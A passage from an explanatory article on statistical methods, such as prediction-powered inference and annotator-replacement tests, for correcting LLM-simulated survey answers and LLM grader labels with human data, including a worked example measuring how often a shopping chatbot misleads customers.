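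Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. A correction that used the same error rates for two models' answers to biology questions confidently identified the less accurate model as the better one. Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model. A result of 0 means the grader's labels carry no information. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's.

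### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can avoid carrying error rates over from old answers by having people rate a random selection of the new ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine those ratings with a model's labels for everything else. Let fᵢ be the model's label for item i, and let the model label all N items. People also rate n of them, and yⱼ is the human label for item j. The estimate is:

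(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first term is the model's average over all items. The second is the average gap between people's ratings and the model's on the items both rated, which estimates and removes the model's bias. If the model flags 30% of all answers, and on the answers people also checked it flags 28% while people flag 20%, the estimate is 30% − 8% = 22%.

A model whose labels are mostly noise can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with a weight, λ, that prevents this:

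ȳ + λ (f̄_all − f̄_checked)

Here ȳ is the average human label, and the two f̄ terms are the model's averages over all items and over the checked ones. Setting λ to 0 removes the model from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human average.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between human and model labels on the same items. With the best λ and a very large number of model labels, n human labels are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels would be alone. A mediocre simulation with a correlation of 0.5 therefore adds little, making 200 human labels equivalent to 267, while a correlation of 0.9 makes them equivalent to about 1,050.

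The method needs the checked items to be a random sample of the full set. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the checked items contain a different share of positive cases than the full set, for example because somebody picked extra deceptive answers to study. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works in that case, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

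The same approach can correct simulated surveys. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that even a small number of human responses can reduce their bias. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys to predict which questions in a long survey will need the most human answers. For example, if the gap between people's judgments and the model's varies twice as much among answers about phones as among answers about kettles, people should read about twice as many answers about phones.

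### Tests of whether a model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets one person aside and compares that person and the model with the remaining raters. On each item, the model gets a point if it agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the person does. The person is scored the same way, so both get a point when they tie. The researcher repeats this for every rater. The model beats a rater if its share of points is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

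The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose a model scores 82 points over 100 items and a rater scores 85. An allowance of 0.2 is enough for the model to count as beating the rater, but 0.1 isn't, because a true gap of 10 points could still produce an observed gap of 3 (p ≈ 0.11).

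At least one of six models passed the test, with some choice of prompt, on nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried. But passing is weak evidence that a model reproduces the variation in people's answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when ratings are categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. A simulation that never included a misled shopper could therefore pass easily, even on labels that mislead a quarter of shoppers.

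In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the test for panels in which different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the mixed panel's agreement must be reliably above 0.56.

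With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. None passed on persuasion or hate speech. On the DICES safety conversations, human agreement was 0.20, and replacing one rating in three with the model's lowered agreement for ten of the eleven models. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, since a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement falls below 0.1.

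In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model than without it. Higher agreement is useful to a researcher who wants one dependable label per item, but it may be a problem for one trying to reproduce an audience that disagrees. Omar and colleagues offer an alternative test, which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. Researchers can also run the original test separately within each demographic group, if at least three members of the group have rated each item.

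### How many people a model is worth

Researchers can also express a simulation's accuracy as the number of real respondents who would be equally informative. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) compare a model to a call centre with a fixed number of people. Each run of the model is a call that reaches one of them at random. After enough calls, the researcher knows exactly what those people think, but more calls won't add anyone new.

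The method estimates the hidden number using questions that people have already answered. For each question, it builds a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers and checks whether the interval contains the human average. The interval narrows as k grows, so a biased simulation eventually excludes that average. In the paper's example, the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%, and the interval excludes the true share once k reaches about 18. The method takes the largest k at which misses are still rare across the questions, then halves it because the intervals were deliberately widened.

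GPT-4o's simulated answers to 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight older models tested. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was about as informative as 20 people or fewer.

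These numbers somewhat understate how well a model does on the typical question, because the interval has to work for about 95% of questions. A model that is nearly right on most questions but badly wrong on one in ten will get a low score. Such a conservative measure makes sense for someone with a new question, who can't tell whether the model will be nearly right or badly wrong on it.

Other researchers define the number differently. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines it as the amount of human data an ordinary machine-learning program would need to predict as well as the model does. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) bases it on the average squared error, so a researcher can add simulated and human respondents together in one budget. For example, on a yes-or-no question where 20% say yes, a simulation that is typically off by 8 points counts as 0.2 × 0.8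 / 0.08² = 25 people.

Using several models raises the number only up to a limit, because the models share errors. If the errors of equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.5, the models together can't be worth more than twice as much as one, however many are used. The same paper reports that leading models improved substantially when given real answers from the same survey, so a few human responses can be useful in the prompt as well as in the correction.

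### An example with 200 human readings

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a shopping chatbot's product advice misleads users. The chatbot gave 5,000 answers last month, and the developer can afford to have people read 200 of them. The developer writes a persona prompt for simulated customers, leaves it unchanged from then on, and picks 200 answers at random.

Each of 200 real customers reads one of these answers. Before and after reading it, they answer factual questions about the product, mixed with irrelevant ones so that they can't easily guess what the study is about. A customer counts as misled if they end up with a false belief that they didn't have before. Simulated customers go through the same procedure for all 5,000 answers.

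The simulation finds that 9% of the 5,000 answers mislead the customer. On the 200 answers that people also read, the invented results are:

| | Person misled | Person not misled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer misled | 16 | 6 |
| Simulated customer not misled | 20 | 158 |

The simulation helps predict which answers mislead customers, but it underestimates how many customers are misled. When it classified an answer as misleading, the real customer was misled 73% of the time, compared with 11% for the other answers. The advice misled 36 of the 200 people (18%) but only 22 of their simulated counterparts (11%), perhaps because the model has too much information about the products.

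The original prediction-powered formula gives 9% + 18% − 11% = 16%. The correlation between the human and simulated results is 0.5, and the best λ, about 0.6, gives 18% + 0.6 × (9% − 11%) = 16.8%. The developer can also treat the simulation as a grader with a sensitivity of 16/36 and a specificity of 158/164.

| Method | Estimated share misled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers alone | 9% | 8% to 10% |
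| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 13% | 4% to 21% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.6 | 17% | 12% to 21% |
| Human readings alone | 18% | 13% to 23% |

The estimate from the simulation alone looks by far the most precise, but it is probably wrong by about half. The best estimate is 17%, and using the simulation made it more precise by about as much as 65 more human readings would have. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much a human reading costs.

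The developer had also decided in advance to look at customers over 65. Of the 50 in the sample, 15 were misled (30%), compared with 21 of the other 150 (14%). The simulated rates were 10% and 11%, so the simulation did not reproduce the difference. The interval for older customers is wide, from about 17% to 43%, but the result is worrying enough to justify devoting the next round of readings to them.

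With one reader per answer, the developer can't tell whether an answer that misled someone would mislead everyone or only a few people. Having three people read each of 66 answers instead would have revealed some of the disagreement and allowed a rather weak replacement test, but it would have made the overall rate less precise, because people who read the same answer tend to react alike.

The developer can reasonably use this simulation to find answers that need rewriting, since the ones it flags are much more likely to mislead. The developer shouldn't use it to announce a rate without the human correction. The same 200 readings can test a replacement for the simulating model, but when the chatbot changes, people will have to read some of its new advice.

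### What no correction repairs

Every method here moves the simulation towards the human sample, so if that sample is unrepresentative, the corrected result will be too. Suppose the 200 readers were online workers who read carefully because they were being paid, while real customers skim the advice on their phones and 30% of them are misled. Prediction-powered inference would still give about 17%, and extra simulated readings would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Weighting the sample can correct for known differences such as age, but haste is much harder to measure.

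A bad question causes the same problem. A simulation corrected with human answers to the Barilla buyers' leading question would have come close to their expert's 57%. The developer's staff must also know the facts about each product. If they wrongly believe that a kettle is dishwasher-safe, customers who learn the truth from the chatbot will count as misled.

A sample of 200 can miss rare but serious errors. If one answer in 200 gives somebody a dangerous false belief, there is a 37% chance that none of the 200 readings will include a case. The simulation can search all 5,000 answers for possible cases, but it may miss those that depend on a mistake the model wouldn't make.
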